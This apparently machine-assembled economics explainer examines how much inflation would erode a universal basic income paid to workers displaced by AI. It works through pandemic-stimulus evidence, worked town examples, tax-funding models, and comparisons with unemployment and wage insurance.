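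Models that trace demand directly attribute more of the inflation to it. *Quantifying the Inflationary Impact of Fiscal Stimulus Under Supply Constraints* (di Giovanni, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the inflation in its model to demand and at least half of that to fiscal stimulus, so stimulus accounts for at least a third. *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?* (Beckworth and Horan, 2025) attributes most of the inflation to demand, though this includes the effects of monetary policy.

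The figures also measure different things. The 3 points from San Francisco are an increase in one year's inflation rate, while the 5% is a rise in the price level over nearly two years. Most of the studies count all fiscal support, including loans to businesses, so their estimates cover more than the checks. But the checks probably had a larger effect than their share of the total would suggest. Hale, Leer and Nechio (2024), in *Fiscal Policy Design and Inflation*, found that fiscal support had a modest effect on inflation across ten economies, and that the effect was larger and came much sooner when governments paid the support as cash.

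The evidence suggests that fiscal support raised American prices by between 2.5% and 5%. It was an important cause of the inflation, but most of the rise would have happened without it.

### How much of the checks a family lost

Suppose a couple with two children earned $30,000 a year and received the full $11,400 from the three checks. The table assumes they spent all their money, their pay didn't rise to make up for the extra inflation, and prices were higher by the full estimated amount throughout 2021 and 2022. It treats the points of inflation in the first two rows as a rise in the price level. The last column repeats the calculation for a similar family earning $100,000.

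| Estimate | Rise in prices | Absorbed share, $30,000 family | Absorbed share, $100,000 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Soyres and colleagues | 2.5% | 15% | 45% |
| Liu and Rivera-Reyes | 3% | 18% | 54% |
| Hazell and Hobler, with the CARES Act | 4.3% | 26% | 76% |
| Arias and colleagues | 5% | 30% | 88% |

The poorer family kept at least 70% of the checks' buying power in every estimate. Several assumptions exaggerate its loss. The first three rows compare the price effect of all fiscal support with the checks alone, although the family may also have received child credits or unemployment benefits. If the checks and child credits raised prices only in proportion to their share of the $5.1 trillion, the 26% would fall to about 5%. The calculation also ignores the jobs the spending saved.

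One assumption works the other way, because prices stayed higher after 2022 but the checks had stopped. If the family's pay never caught up with the 4.3%, higher prices would cancel out the checks after about nine years. A one-off payment carries this risk because the price rise can outlast it, whereas a UBI would keep arriving.

Savings also affect who gains, as they did in the model by Kaplan and colleagues. Brzoza-Brzezina, Jablonska and colleagues (2026) modelled the effects of pandemic stimulus on people of different ages, assuming that future taxes would not cover all of its cost. Young households gained, while middle-aged and older ones mostly bore the cost, partly because inflation reduced the value of what they owned. Some age groups ended up worse off even though all received large payments.

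### Whether companies used the inflation to raise profits

Many people blamed companies for the inflation. Profits rose sharply in 2021, and in 2023 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City estimated that prices had risen 3.4% more than production costs in 2021. Consumer prices rose 5.8% that year, so higher markups could account for more than half of the increase. The economists thought companies had most likely raised prices because they expected their costs to rise.

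In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco looked at the whole recovery and reached a different conclusion. Markups had jumped in some industries, including cars and oil products, but the average markup across the economy had hardly changed. This suggests that higher markups explain part of the first year's inflation but not the inflation as a whole.

Bernanke and Blanchard estimate that a 30% rise in energy prices would raise the price level by about 3% in the long run. Energy makes up 7.4% of what consumers buy, so higher energy bills would directly account for 2.2%. The rest comes from other businesses, such as airlines and bakeries, raising their prices when their own energy bills go up. Increases in food prices spread to other goods in a similar way.

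They also accept that some markups rose because demand was strong and supply was limited. Car production fell in 2021 because of a chip shortage, and by the third quarter dealers had record low stocks. A dealer with five cars and twenty buyers could charge more even if its costs hadn't changed. In 2019, those buyers could have gone to a competitor with a full lot.

The checks and the markups are largely compatible explanations for the inflation. The checks added to the demand that let sellers with little stock charge more. A UBI could have the same effect wherever supply is tight, and recipients would lose the same purchasing power whether the higher prices covered sellers' costs or increased their profits.

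### What a central bank can do about it

When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, mortgages, car loans and business loans cost more, so households and companies borrow and spend less. In principle, the Fed can cut their spending by as much as a UBI adds, leaving total demand and average prices about where they were. Recipients could still buy more because people who would have borrowed would buy less. Higher rates hurt workers whose jobs depend on borrowing, such as builders, and raising rates too far causes a recession.

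The Federal Reserve didn't offset the stimulus in 2021. Hazell and Hobler found that short-term interest rates didn't respond to the Georgia result, so borrowing became cheaper after allowing for inflation. Scott Sumner, an economist who blames the inflation mainly on monetary policy, compares the episode to a bus that goes off a mountain road with no guardrail, where people can reasonably blame either the driver or the missing guardrail. In *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique* (2026), he predicts that today's central bank would be far more likely to offset a similar stimulus.

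His best example is the 1980s, when President Reagan's tax cuts and military spending greatly increased deficits. Tight monetary policy still brought inflation down from double digits to about 4%. But unemployment went above 10% in 1982, a serious drawback for a policy meant to help people without jobs.

Arias and colleagues tested the idea by putting the pandemic payments into their model of the 2008 recession. Prices rose less in the model than they did after 2020, because interest rates responded faster and more strongly in the 2008 period. The payments also raised output less. A central bank that cancels the inflation from a payment therefore also cancels part of the payment's benefit to employment.

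In early 2023, there were about 1.8 job openings for each unemployed person. Bernanke and Blanchard calculated that lowering this ratio to 1.2 over two years would cut inflation to about 2.7%. Unemployment would then be 3.6% if employers and workers became as good at finding each other as they were before the pandemic, or 4.3% if they didn't, a difference of about 1.2 million people in today's labor force. Reaching the 2% inflation target would require higher unemployment for a time.

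The outcome was close to their better case. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, inflation fell below 4% by the end of that year, and unemployment stayed below 4%. Energy prices and shortages had eased by themselves, which helped bring inflation down. The extra demand from a debt-financed UBI would not fade in the same way, so interest rates would have to stay higher for as long as the payments continued.

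The village trials couldn't capture the central bank's response. *Resolving the Fiscal Price Puzzle* (Choi and Koh, 2026) finds that government spending in one area raises prices there, but the central bank's reaction holds down inflation across the whole currency area. Estimates from villages or American states could therefore overstate how much a national payment would raise prices.

### A permanent payment funded by taxes

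The pandemic checks raised demand partly because the government borrowed to fund them instead of raising taxes at the time. In some economic theories, households save all of a debt-financed payment to cover the future taxes that will repay the debt. In others, households spend part of it, and deficits raise demand and prices. *Deficits and Inflation* (Angeletos, Lian and Wolf, 2026) compares the two groups of theories. The American experience fits the second group better. Taxes collected at the same time as the payment would remove most of the effect. If recipients spend 60 cents of each dollar and the taxpayers who fund it cut their spending by 40 cents, the payment adds 20 cents to demand instead of 60.

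Supply would probably also keep up better with a UBI. When the third check went out, ports were congested, carmakers lacked chips and many people were still avoiding restaurants, so demand was concentrated on goods that factories couldn't make quickly. A government could phase in a UBI over several years, which would give sellers time to expand.

A UBI would be more likely than the pandemic payments to raise prices, because it would be several times larger and because people tend to spend more of a payment they expect to continue. Arias and colleagues cite research on lasting increases in American Social Security benefits between 1952 and 1991, which found that an increase worth 1% of personal income raised consumption by 1.2% in the month it arrived. The effect soon faded, possibly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in response.

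Their results give a rough idea of what would happen without taxes to fund the UBI. A lasting rise in payments worth 1% of GDP raises the price level by about 2% after five years. A UBI of $1,000 a month would cost more than 10% of GDP, so it would leave prices at least 20% higher. This estimate extrapolates from very small changes to one about a hundred times as large, and it assumes that the Federal Reserve reacts as it usually did before the pandemic. For the couple earning $30,000, who would receive $24,000 a year, a 20% rise in prices would offset about 38% of the payment. A displaced worker with no other income would lose about 17% of the payment's buying power.

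## Models of a basic income when AI replaces workers

The estimate that a debt-financed UBI would raise prices by at least 20% assumes that people receive it on top of their ordinary incomes. If AI has put many people out of work, part of the payment replaces lost spending, and only the rest can push prices up.

### How much of the payment is extra spending

Suppose a town has 100 working households and a few business owners. AI replaces the workers in 10 households, which lose $50,000 a year each, and the owners keep the $500,000 as profit. The government then taxes the owners $1.2 million and pays $12,000 to each of the 100 households. For each dollar their income changes, displaced households change their spending by 90 cents, the other households by 50 cents and the owners by 10 cents.

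| Group | Change in income | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 displaced households | −$380,000 | −$342,000 |
| 90 other households | +$1,080,000 | +$540,000 |
| Owners | −$700,000 | −$70,000 |
| Whole town | 0 | +$128,000 |

The town spends $128,000 more than it did before the layoffs, about a tenth of the $1.2 million in payments. If it used to spend $5 million a year and shops couldn't sell anything extra, prices would rise 2.6%. If all the payments were new spending, prices would rise 24%. With the 2.6% rise, a displaced household with no other income could buy 2.5% less with its payment.

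This calculation compares the town with its past, but the share of the payment lost to higher prices depends on how much the payment itself raises them. Without the payment, the layoffs would have cut spending by $400,000, so the payment adds $528,000 to that lower level of spending. If prices had fallen 8% along with spending, the payment would raise them 11% from their lower level, and the displaced household would lose 10% of the payment to higher prices. But shops that lose customers often cut hours and staff before they cut prices much. The town would then have spare capacity, and much of the payment would go toward sales that its shops could easily make again.

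The result depends on how many households lose work, who pays for the basic income, and how much the owners cut their spending. If 14 households lost their jobs instead of 10, the town would spend slightly less than before the layoffs, even with the payments. If the government taxed the 90 working households instead of the owners, spending would be $352,000 lower than before the layoffs. If it created the money, spending would be $248,000 higher. The tax on owners takes $700,000 more from them than they gained from the layoffs, and total spending would fall if they cut their own spending by more than 28 cents for each dollar of that loss.

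The assumption that owners spend little of any extra income has some support. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite evidence that people with high incomes save a larger share of their income. They warn that if AI moves income to such people, demand could stay below what the economy can produce for years, and not only in recessions. A UBI could then raise spending a lot before it raised prices.

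### Whether AI could produce enough to prevent inflation

Elon Musk argues that there would be almost unlimited room to pay a basic income without raising prices. In a post on April 17, 2026, he called for a "universal high income" paid by federal check, and predicted that AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". In June he predicted that output would grow faster than the money supply and cause deflation, a fall in the price level, according to Fortune (2026). Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* that he also suggested the Treasury pay people directly.

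Musk's reasoning is sound in principle, because prices depend on how much people spend relative to how much there is to buy. The difficulty is how fast output would have to grow. Suppose the government creates new money worth 10% of the country's total income every year, which is a little less than the cost of giving everyone $1,000 a month, and people spend each dollar once a year. Total spending then grows 11% a year, and output has to grow just as fast to keep prices steady.

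When people online asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that output would be "several orders of magnitude higher" than today, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. If output grew by two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, in 30 years, it would grow almost 17% a year, which would be enough to prevent inflation. Over 50 years, it would grow just under 10% a year, which would not quite be enough. In the fastest of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI makes the economy only about 9% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

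Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long campaigned for a UBI, calls Musk's prediction possible but "wishful thinking". In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he argues that a government can't rely on fast growth to pay for a UBI year after year. It would eventually have to reduce spending by wealthier people to make room for spending by everyone else, and he thinks taxes are the best way to do this. He also reports that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% 50 years ago. That is far below the cost of sending everyone a check, so it is presumably a net figure.

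*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, agrees with Musk that AI will almost certainly push prices down, as other technologies have. It gives the example of translation, where automation lowered prices and people bought more of it, while some translators specialized and others left the trade. But the article disagrees with Musk about jobs, arguing that people will find new work, as they have for 300 years, unless the government pays them to stay at home. If that is right, a UBI would reduce output just when workers needed to change jobs, which would make inflation more likely. If machines can instead do most of the work, people who stop working would reduce output much less. Dynan and colleagues similarly write that a smaller labor supply may not worry policymakers in an economy that is permanently short of jobs.

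For now, AI is raising some prices. Goldman Sachs estimated in May 2026 that it had added about 0.3 percentage points to a year's inflation on the core PCE index, which leaves out food and energy, and 0.1 points on the core consumer price index. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*, describes three reasons:

- Data centers compete with other buyers for memory chips and batteries. Goldman's analysts expected computers and most smartphones to cost about 10% more by the end of the year.
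- Software companies have added AI features and raised their subscription prices, by 30% for Microsoft's personal plan and 45% for the accounting program QuickBooks.
- Data centers use a lot of electricity, and household electricity prices had risen 4.6% in a year.

Goldman expected AI to add about 0.3 percentage points to inflation over the following 12 months and to lower inflation only later, once productivity gains were widespread. That increase is small, about $90 a year for a household that spends $30,000. But investment in AI can add to demand before AI adds much to supply, and a UBI introduced during the construction boom would add to demand at the same time.

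### Land and other things that AI can't make

Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, raised a different objection to Musk's post. He wrote that if everyone gets a large check, everyone competes for the same houses, land and schools, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. Cheap robots might build more homes, but only so many can fit in the most desirable locations.

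*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, ordinary goods, and a scarce good in fixed supply, such as land. AI makes the automated good cheaper to produce, and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. Land rents rise if people then spend less in total on the automated good, because they have more left for everything else, including land. Rents don't change if the lower price leads people to buy so much more of the automated good that they spend the same amount on it as before.

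For example, suppose a country has $100 billion worth of labor and materials. It uses $40 billion to make the automated good and $60 billion to make ordinary goods, and people like to spend as much on land as on ordinary goods, so rents are also $60 billion. Then AI makes the automated good ten times cheaper:

| Increase in purchases of the automated good | Spending on it | Land rents |
|---|---|---|
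| 4 times as much | $16 billion | $84 billion |
| 10 times as much | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| 12 times as much | $48 billion | $52 billion |

Rents rise in the first row because people soon have all they want of the automated good. Groceries are probably like this, since few people would eat ten times as much food if it cost a tenth as much. Even if spending on the automated good fell almost to zero, rents in this example could rise by at most two-thirds, to $100 billion. Rents that rise because AI makes other things cheaper would rise even without a UBI, so this increase doesn't count toward the absorbed share.

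Song's model also accounts for a UBI's own effect on rents. When the government moves a dollar from one person to another, rents rise only if the recipient spends more of it on scarce things than the taxpayer would have. Suppose recipients spend 15 cents of an extra dollar on land and the owners who pay the tax would have spent 5 cents. Rents then rise by a little over 10 cents per dollar transferred, because landlords also spend part of their extra income on land. If both groups spent the same share, a tax-financed UBI would not change rents.

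That result is too reassuring about housing, because the model has only one scarce good. In reality, taxing owners might free up land in expensive districts while tenants with more money compete for the same small flats. Song also leaves out construction and moving, which usually limit rent increases over time. The model fixes the price of ordinary goods at one, so it can show land becoming expensive relative to them but not general inflation.

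Computing power could be scarce in the same way. If improvements in AI keep getting more work out of the same chips, Song finds that the income from owning chips eventually disappears. But if the chips or their electricity supply put a hard limit on how much AI can produce, the price stays above cost and chip owners keep the difference. In one pair of simulations, the owners' income fell from 64 to almost zero in the first case and rose from 446 to 607 in the second. Musk's prediction of falling prices therefore depends on whether companies can keep building data centers and power stations, and on how capable AI becomes.

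### Whether a UBI would change how much companies automate

The town's net spending depended on how many households AI had displaced, so it matters whether a UBI would lead companies to replace more workers or fewer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines this question with a model of competing firms that each decide how many jobs to give to AI.

In a hypothetical industry of seven equal firms, with numbers that match some of the paper's illustrations, a worker costs $50,000 a year and AI does the same job for $15,000. Replacing the worker saves the firm $35,000. The worker finds other income worth 30% of the old wage, so their income falls by $35,000. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. The firm that made the layoff loses only a seventh of that, $2,500, and its rivals lose the other $15,000.

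Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so each firm automates until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $32,500, its saving minus its own lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at $17,500, because they would count the sales lost by all of them. Acting separately, they automate almost twice as many jobs and all end up with lower profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a trap because no firm gains by automating less on its own.

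Suppose a UBI adds $7 million to the industry's sales. Each firm sells $1 million more whether or not it automates the next job, so the gain from automating that job is still $32,500 and the firm makes the same choice. UBI recipients are better off, but just as many people lose their jobs. If higher profits attracted new firms, the UBI could lead to slightly more automation, because each firm would lose less in sales per layoff. With ten firms, each would lose only $1,750.

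Prices can change in this model, and in its basic version only prices respond to changes in spending. AI and workers produce the same amount per job, so output is fixed and the price is the industry's sales revenue divided by its output. If layoffs cut revenue from $40 million to $38 million, the price falls 5%, and a UBI that adds $2 million returns it to its original level. The price rises above that level only if the payments add more spending than the layoffs removed.

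In another version, AI produces more per job than a worker does. If AI did half of the jobs and produced twice as much as a worker in each, output would be 50% higher, and spending could also grow 50% without pushing the price above its old level. New firms would also add to output. This is a modest form of Musk's argument that doesn't require output to grow a hundredfold.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation equal to the sales that each firm's layoffs cost its rivals, which would be $15,000 per job in this example. Their conclusion about the UBI applies to one funded from general revenue. A UBI funded by an automation tax would change firms' choices, but because of the tax, not the payment. Money paid only to displaced workers would also help, because it would replace the sales lost to each layoff. Their model covers one industry and one period, so it can't show how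 quickly workers would find new jobs.

### Who would pay for it

The example assumed that the town's owners could pay the $1.2 million. Dynan and colleagues give a better idea of how much AI might add to public budgets. They start from official American forecasts for the next 30 years, in which federal debt rises from 101% to 175% of GDP, and add faster growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of labor and capital combined.

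| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion | +16% | −39% of GDP |
| 2 | 0.5 points a year | None | The richest fifth | +16% | −49% of GDP |
| 3 | 0.5 points a year | 2% | The richest fifth | +16% | −49% of GDP |
| 4 | 1 point a year | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | +35% | −49% of GDP |

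The fourth scenario is closest to the one UBI supporters have in mind. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the second scenario, but the budget improves no more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra income from capital, compared with 25.9% of the extra income in the second scenario.

They estimate that a UBI of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the government now spends on everything except defense and interest. In the fourth scenario, the debt reduction from AI over 30 years would pay for about three years of it. A smaller UBI of $1,000 a month would take at least 10% of GDP. That is more than all the extra output from AI after ten years, about half of it after twenty, and a little under a third after thirty. The government could therefore eventually fund a UBI from AI's gains if it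 taxed them much more heavily than it does now. In the early years, most of the money would have to come from people's existing incomes.

Taxes differ in their effect on prices. Taxing wealthy savers reduces spending only a little, so it does the least to offset what recipients spend, and Dynan and colleagues add that it would discourage investment and slow growth. A consumption tax would reduce spending more but raise shop prices, so recipients would pay part of it themselves. A tax on AI use would presumably make AI services more expensive. The government could also buy shares in companies and pay people from the profits, much as Alaska does with its oil fund, but it would have to borrow or tax to buy the shares.

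Jackson and Kanik (2026) calculate how high the tax would have to be as AI improves in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. Their model has workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff, and workers who help build AI, such as engineers. The cost of AI sets the first group's wage, because no employer will pay a person more than AI costs for the same work. The second group's wages rise faster than the economy grows, because AI companies and other employers compete for them.

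The table applies their equations to the simplest case. The two groups are the same size, each earns $50,000 when companies start to use AI, and only the second group can build it.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax on builders to restore the $50,000 | Tax on builders to share output equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
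| 2 times higher | $35,400 | $70,700 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 times higher | $25,000 | $100,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 times higher | $16,700 | $150,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 times higher | $12,500 | $200,000 | 19% | 47% |

If the aim is only to protect replaceable workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises to a peak of 25% and then falls, because the builders' incomes eventually grow faster than the shortfall. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate keeps rising. A UBI falls between these two aims, depending on its size, and needs a higher rate because the builders receive it too. When AI is four times as productive, a 25% tax on builders could pay each replaceable worker the missing $25,000. A UBI of $25,000 for everyone would need a 50% tax on the builders, who would get half of it back. Each group's income would be the same under either policy.

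In the model, people work the same hours whatever the tax, so raising it from 25% to 50% doesn't reduce output. Real engineers might work less or move abroad. Jackson and Kanik also fix the price of finished goods at one, so AI can become cheaper relative to other things but the price level can't rise. Their result shows who could afford to pay for a UBI, but not whether it would cause inflation.

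Taxing AI companies' profits may not raise enough at first to compensate the workers AI replaces. Jackson and Kanik consider a single company that controls AI and charges a high price for it, which slows automation and protects some wages. Early on, the company's profit grows more slowly than the replaced workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax the wages of the people who build AI. Later, the profit alone would cover the losses.

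If AI replaces workers faster than new roles appear, more people need benefits while the government collects less income tax to fund them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates this with junior analysts in Britain. The country can support people who lose their jobs only to the extent that it taxes the income from automation. In the simulation, the number of people out of work depends on the balance between lost tasks and new ones, which the modeller sets rather than estimates. Growiec and colleagues think some form of UBI may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work, although they warn that it is expensive and could reduce productivity.

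### Why forecasts of a UBI disagree

Economists who model UBIs of similar size can reach opposite conclusions about their effect on the economy. In 2017 the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, forecast that paying every adult $1,000 a month with borrowed money would make the economy about 12.6% larger after eight years than it would otherwise be. The main version of the forecast showed no gain if taxes on households paid for the UBI.

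The economists Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández reached much less optimistic conclusions about the long run in a 2024 model. *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) describes how people in the 2024 model pass through twenty stages of life, deciding whether to go to college, how much to save for retirement and how much wealth to pass on. Daruich and Fernández found that the taxes needed for a UBI discourage work, saving and investment in children's skills, which leaves later generations worse off. Dynan and colleagues note that similar models have reached a range of conclusions.

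The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about what limits output. The Roosevelt forecast assumes that the economy has room to produce more, so extra spending leads to extra production, and that neither the payments nor the taxes lead people to work less. In Daruich and Fernández's model, output depends on how much people work, save and learn, so extra spending can't raise it and higher taxes can reduce it. Suppose a UBI funded by borrowing and worth 12% of the average income raises total spending by 12%. The table shows what each kind of assumption would mean for prices if people's other incomes stayed the same. The 5% fall in the third row is only an illustration.

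| Assumption about output | Price rise | Absorbed share, no other income | Absorbed share, average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 12%, because the economy has room | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stays the same | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| Falls 5%, because people work and save less | 18% | 15% | 142% |

The choice of assumption matters far more to someone on an average income than to a displaced worker, who keeps at least 85% of the payment in every row.

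Heavy job losses to AI would make the first row more plausible, because more people would be available to work while AI increased what companies could produce. But those workers have to be available when the payments begin. If the town with 100 households had introduced the same UBI before anyone lost a job, the payments would have added $480,000 to spending instead of $128,000. With output fixed, prices would have risen 9.6% instead of 2.6%. With unemployment at 4.0%, the United States is much closer to the town before the layoffs.

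## How much of a lost wage a basic income would replace after prices rise

Even in the economy of five people, where new money paid for the UBI and output was fixed, a displaced worker with no other income kept about four-fifths of the payment's buying power. But a small payment still falls well short of a salary. Offset is the share of the lost wage that the payment replaces after adjusting for higher prices.

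### A $60,000 wage and a $12,000 payment

An insurance claims handler who earned $60,000 a year loses her job to AI and now lives on a UBI of $12,000. If prices don't change, the payment replaces 20% of her wage. The table shows how that share falls as prices rise.

| Rise in prices | A case that produces roughly this rise | What $12,000 buys | Share of the wage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Idle shops and workers meet all the extra demand | $12,000 | 20% |
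| 3% | The town of 100 households, after AI has taken ten jobs | $11,650 | 19.4% |
| 10% | The same town, with no layoffs | $10,910 | 18.2% |
| 24% | New money pays for everything and output is fixed | $9,680 | 16.1% |

In the last row, she is about $50,300 a year worse off than when she had a job. She loses $48,000 of that because the payment is smaller than her old wage, and the other $2,300 because of higher prices.

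A larger payment would help her more, even though it would raise prices further. In the economy of five people, where the average income was $50,000 and output was fixed, each $500 of new money per person raised prices by 1%. A payment of $6,000 would raise prices 12% and replace 9% of her lost wage, while a payment of $24,000 would raise prices 48% and replace 27%.

The result also depends on what the worker used to earn. With no change in prices, $12,000 replaces half of a $24,000 wage but only 8% of a $150,000 one, so a UBI would replace the smallest share of wages for the well-paid office workers whose jobs AI may threaten. The share is a little higher after taxes. If the claims handler took home $50,000 and the payment is tax-free, it replaces 24% of her take-home pay. The payment replaces a smaller share once lost benefits are counted. Employers are the largest source of health coverage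 for Americans under 65, according to Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*. If her employer had been paying $8,000 a year for her insurance, her total loss is $68,000, and the payment replaces under 18% of it.

Family size matters more than any of this. If the government pays children as well as adults, a couple with two children receives $48,000, which is 80% of the lost wage, or 65% after a 24% rise in prices. If it pays only adults, the couple receives $24,000, or 40% of the wage before any price rise. A single person without children receives the least, $12,000, or 20% of the wage before any price rise.

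If AI makes prices fall, as Elon Musk predicts, that would help her too. But prices would have to fall 80% for $12,000 to buy what her $60,000 wage used to buy.

### If only rents rise

The claims handler pays $1,500 a month in rent, or $18,000 a year. That is $6,000 more than her yearly UBI, so she has to use savings to stay in her flat even if her landlord doesn't raise the rent.

OpenResearch participants' spending suggested that rents might rise about 12% before builders could respond and 3% afterwards. A 12% increase would cost her $2,160 a year, leaving $9,840 of the payment and an offset of 16.4%. A 3% increase would cost her $540 and leave an offset of 19.1%. The 12% rent increase would cost her almost as much as the 24% increase in all prices did in the table. This is because the table counts only the lost value of the payment, while here she also pays higher rent out of her savings.

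She could reduce the loss by moving. In a flat that used to cost $700 a month, a 12% increase would cost her about $1,000 a year, and her offset would be 18.3%. She would also save $9,600 a year in rent at the old prices, more than four times what the increase would cost her if she stayed. But she would have a worse home, which the offset doesn't count.

### The most a flat payment can replace

A government can't give everyone more than the average person produces. If output per person is $50,000, an equal payment to everyone could be worth at most $50,000, and only if the government took everything anybody earned. The share of a wage that a UBI replaces is therefore

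offset = (share of output paid out × output per person) ÷ lost wage

For the $60,000 wage, measured at today's prices, this gives:

| Share of output paid out as a UBI | Output of $50,000 per person | Output of $100,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 24% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 42% | 83% |
| 100% | 83% | 167% |

Creating money doesn't get around this limit. If the government printed $60,000 for everyone when output per person was $50,000, prices would rise 120%, and the payment would buy what $27,300 bought before, or 45% of the wage. If output per person were $100,000, prices would rise 60% and the payment would replace 62.5% of the wage. Sceptics are right that higher prices would cancel out a large part of a UBI big enough to match a typical wage, unless AI had already made the economy much more productive.

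The practical limit is lower than the table suggests, because some output has to go to new machines, buildings and public services. If those took 40% of output, an economy producing $100,000 per person could give everyone $60,000 only by sharing all household spending equally, so nobody would gain anything by working.

If a UBI stayed at 24% of output, it would replace the whole $60,000 wage once output reached $250,000 per person. Starting from $50,000, that would take about 54 years if output per person grew 3% a year and 17 years if it grew 10%. In the fastest scenario Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds 35% to output over 30 years, which would raise the share of the wage replaced from 20% to 27%.

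American output per person is already above $90,000, so the second column is closer to today's economy. The $12,000 payment would take about an eighth of output, and a $60,000 payment about two-thirds.

Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if the economy grew explosively, a payment set as a share of GDP could become what Musk calls a universal high income. But it might not close the gap between people with jobs and people without. If output doubled and the claims handler's old job now paid $120,000, a payment of $24,000 would still be a fifth of that wage.

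### Paying everyone or paying the people who lost jobs

In this version of the 100-household town, the ten displaced workers each lost a $60,000 job, and the business owners pay for whatever the government does. As before, displaced households spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, other households 50 cents and owners 10 cents.

The table compares a UBI with three targeted policies. A negative income tax is a payment that shrinks as earnings rise. Here it starts at $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so anyone earning $24,000 or more gets nothing. Unemployment insurance replaces half of the old wage. Wage insurance covers part of the pay cut for people who take a worse-paid job. In this example, all ten find work at $40,000, and the insurance pays half of each person's $20,000 pay cut.

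| Policy | Yearly cost | Share of lost wages replaced | Cost per lost dollar replaced | Extra spending per lost dollar replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $1,200,000 | 20% | $10 | $4.40 |
| Negative income tax | $120,000 | 20% | $1 | $0.80 |
| Unemployment insurance | $300,000 | 50% | $1 | $0.80 |
| Wage insurance | $100,000 | 50% | $1 | $0.80 |

The layoffs cut the town's spending by $480,000. Unemployment insurance restores half of that, so shops still sell less than before and have little reason to raise prices. The UBI adds $528,000, slightly more than the layoffs removed. A UBI that replaced half of each lost wage would have to pay every household $30,000, putting spending $840,000 above its old level. If the town used to spend $5 million and shops couldn't sell more goods, prices would rise about 17%, and the payment would replace 43% of the wage instead of 50%.

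Much of the difference between a UBI and a negative income tax disappears if the government taxes the UBI back. A 50 percent tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would take $12,000 from every worker who still had a $60,000 job, the same amount the UBI had paid them. Their spending wouldn't change, and the net cost would fall to $120,000. The drawback, as with a negative income tax, is that low-paid workers would lose half of every dollar they earned.

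Paying only the unemployed saves less, compared with a UBI, as more people lose their jobs. With about 308 million recipients (Bourne's figure) and 6.9 million unemployed people (the November 2026 count), a UBI would cost about $45 for each dollar that reached an unemployed person directly. That would fall to about $18 if unemployment rose to 10% of today's labor force, and to about $7 if it rose to 25%.

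### Who would miss out on targeted payments

The table assumes that targeted payments reach everyone they are meant for, which they often don't. The Economic Security Project warns that most unemployed workers may not apply for unemployment insurance. If only 40% of the town's displaced workers claimed it, the programme would replace 20% of the town's lost wages, the same share as the UBI.

Young people are likely to miss out on unemployment insurance even if they apply. Ioana Marinescu, who worked on the study of Alaska's dividend, argues in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) that this insurance depends on having worked before, so it doesn't guarantee support to people with short work histories or those who have been out of work for a long time. Because nobody knows how many jobs AI will take or for how long, she considers an unconditional payment a practical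 safety net. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure, but would still receive a UBI.

Unemployment insurance also runs out, and Anthropic's June 2026 economic policy framework cites research showing that spending drops sharply when it does. Governments can pay it for longer. Research on the Great Recession and the pandemic found that extended benefits helped families pay for essentials and did little to discourage people from looking for work. Old computer systems are harder to fix. During the pandemic, many American states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

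Wage insurance pays only people who find another job. Where jobs exist, it can be very cheap. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* reports that an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade raised their chances of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit costs. Anthropic points out that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance should also be the least likely of these policies to raise prices, since the people who receive it are producing something. But if AI took most of the jobs that displaced workers could do, it would pay out almost nothing.

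### When to switch to a universal payment

Several recent proposals start with targeted help and keep a UBI in reserve. In its framework, Anthropic ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it favors wage insurance and tax credits for companies that retain staff. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and add monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out. It lists a UBI only among the options for unemployment above any historical peak, along with others such as a national investment fund, and is not yet ready to recommend any of those options.

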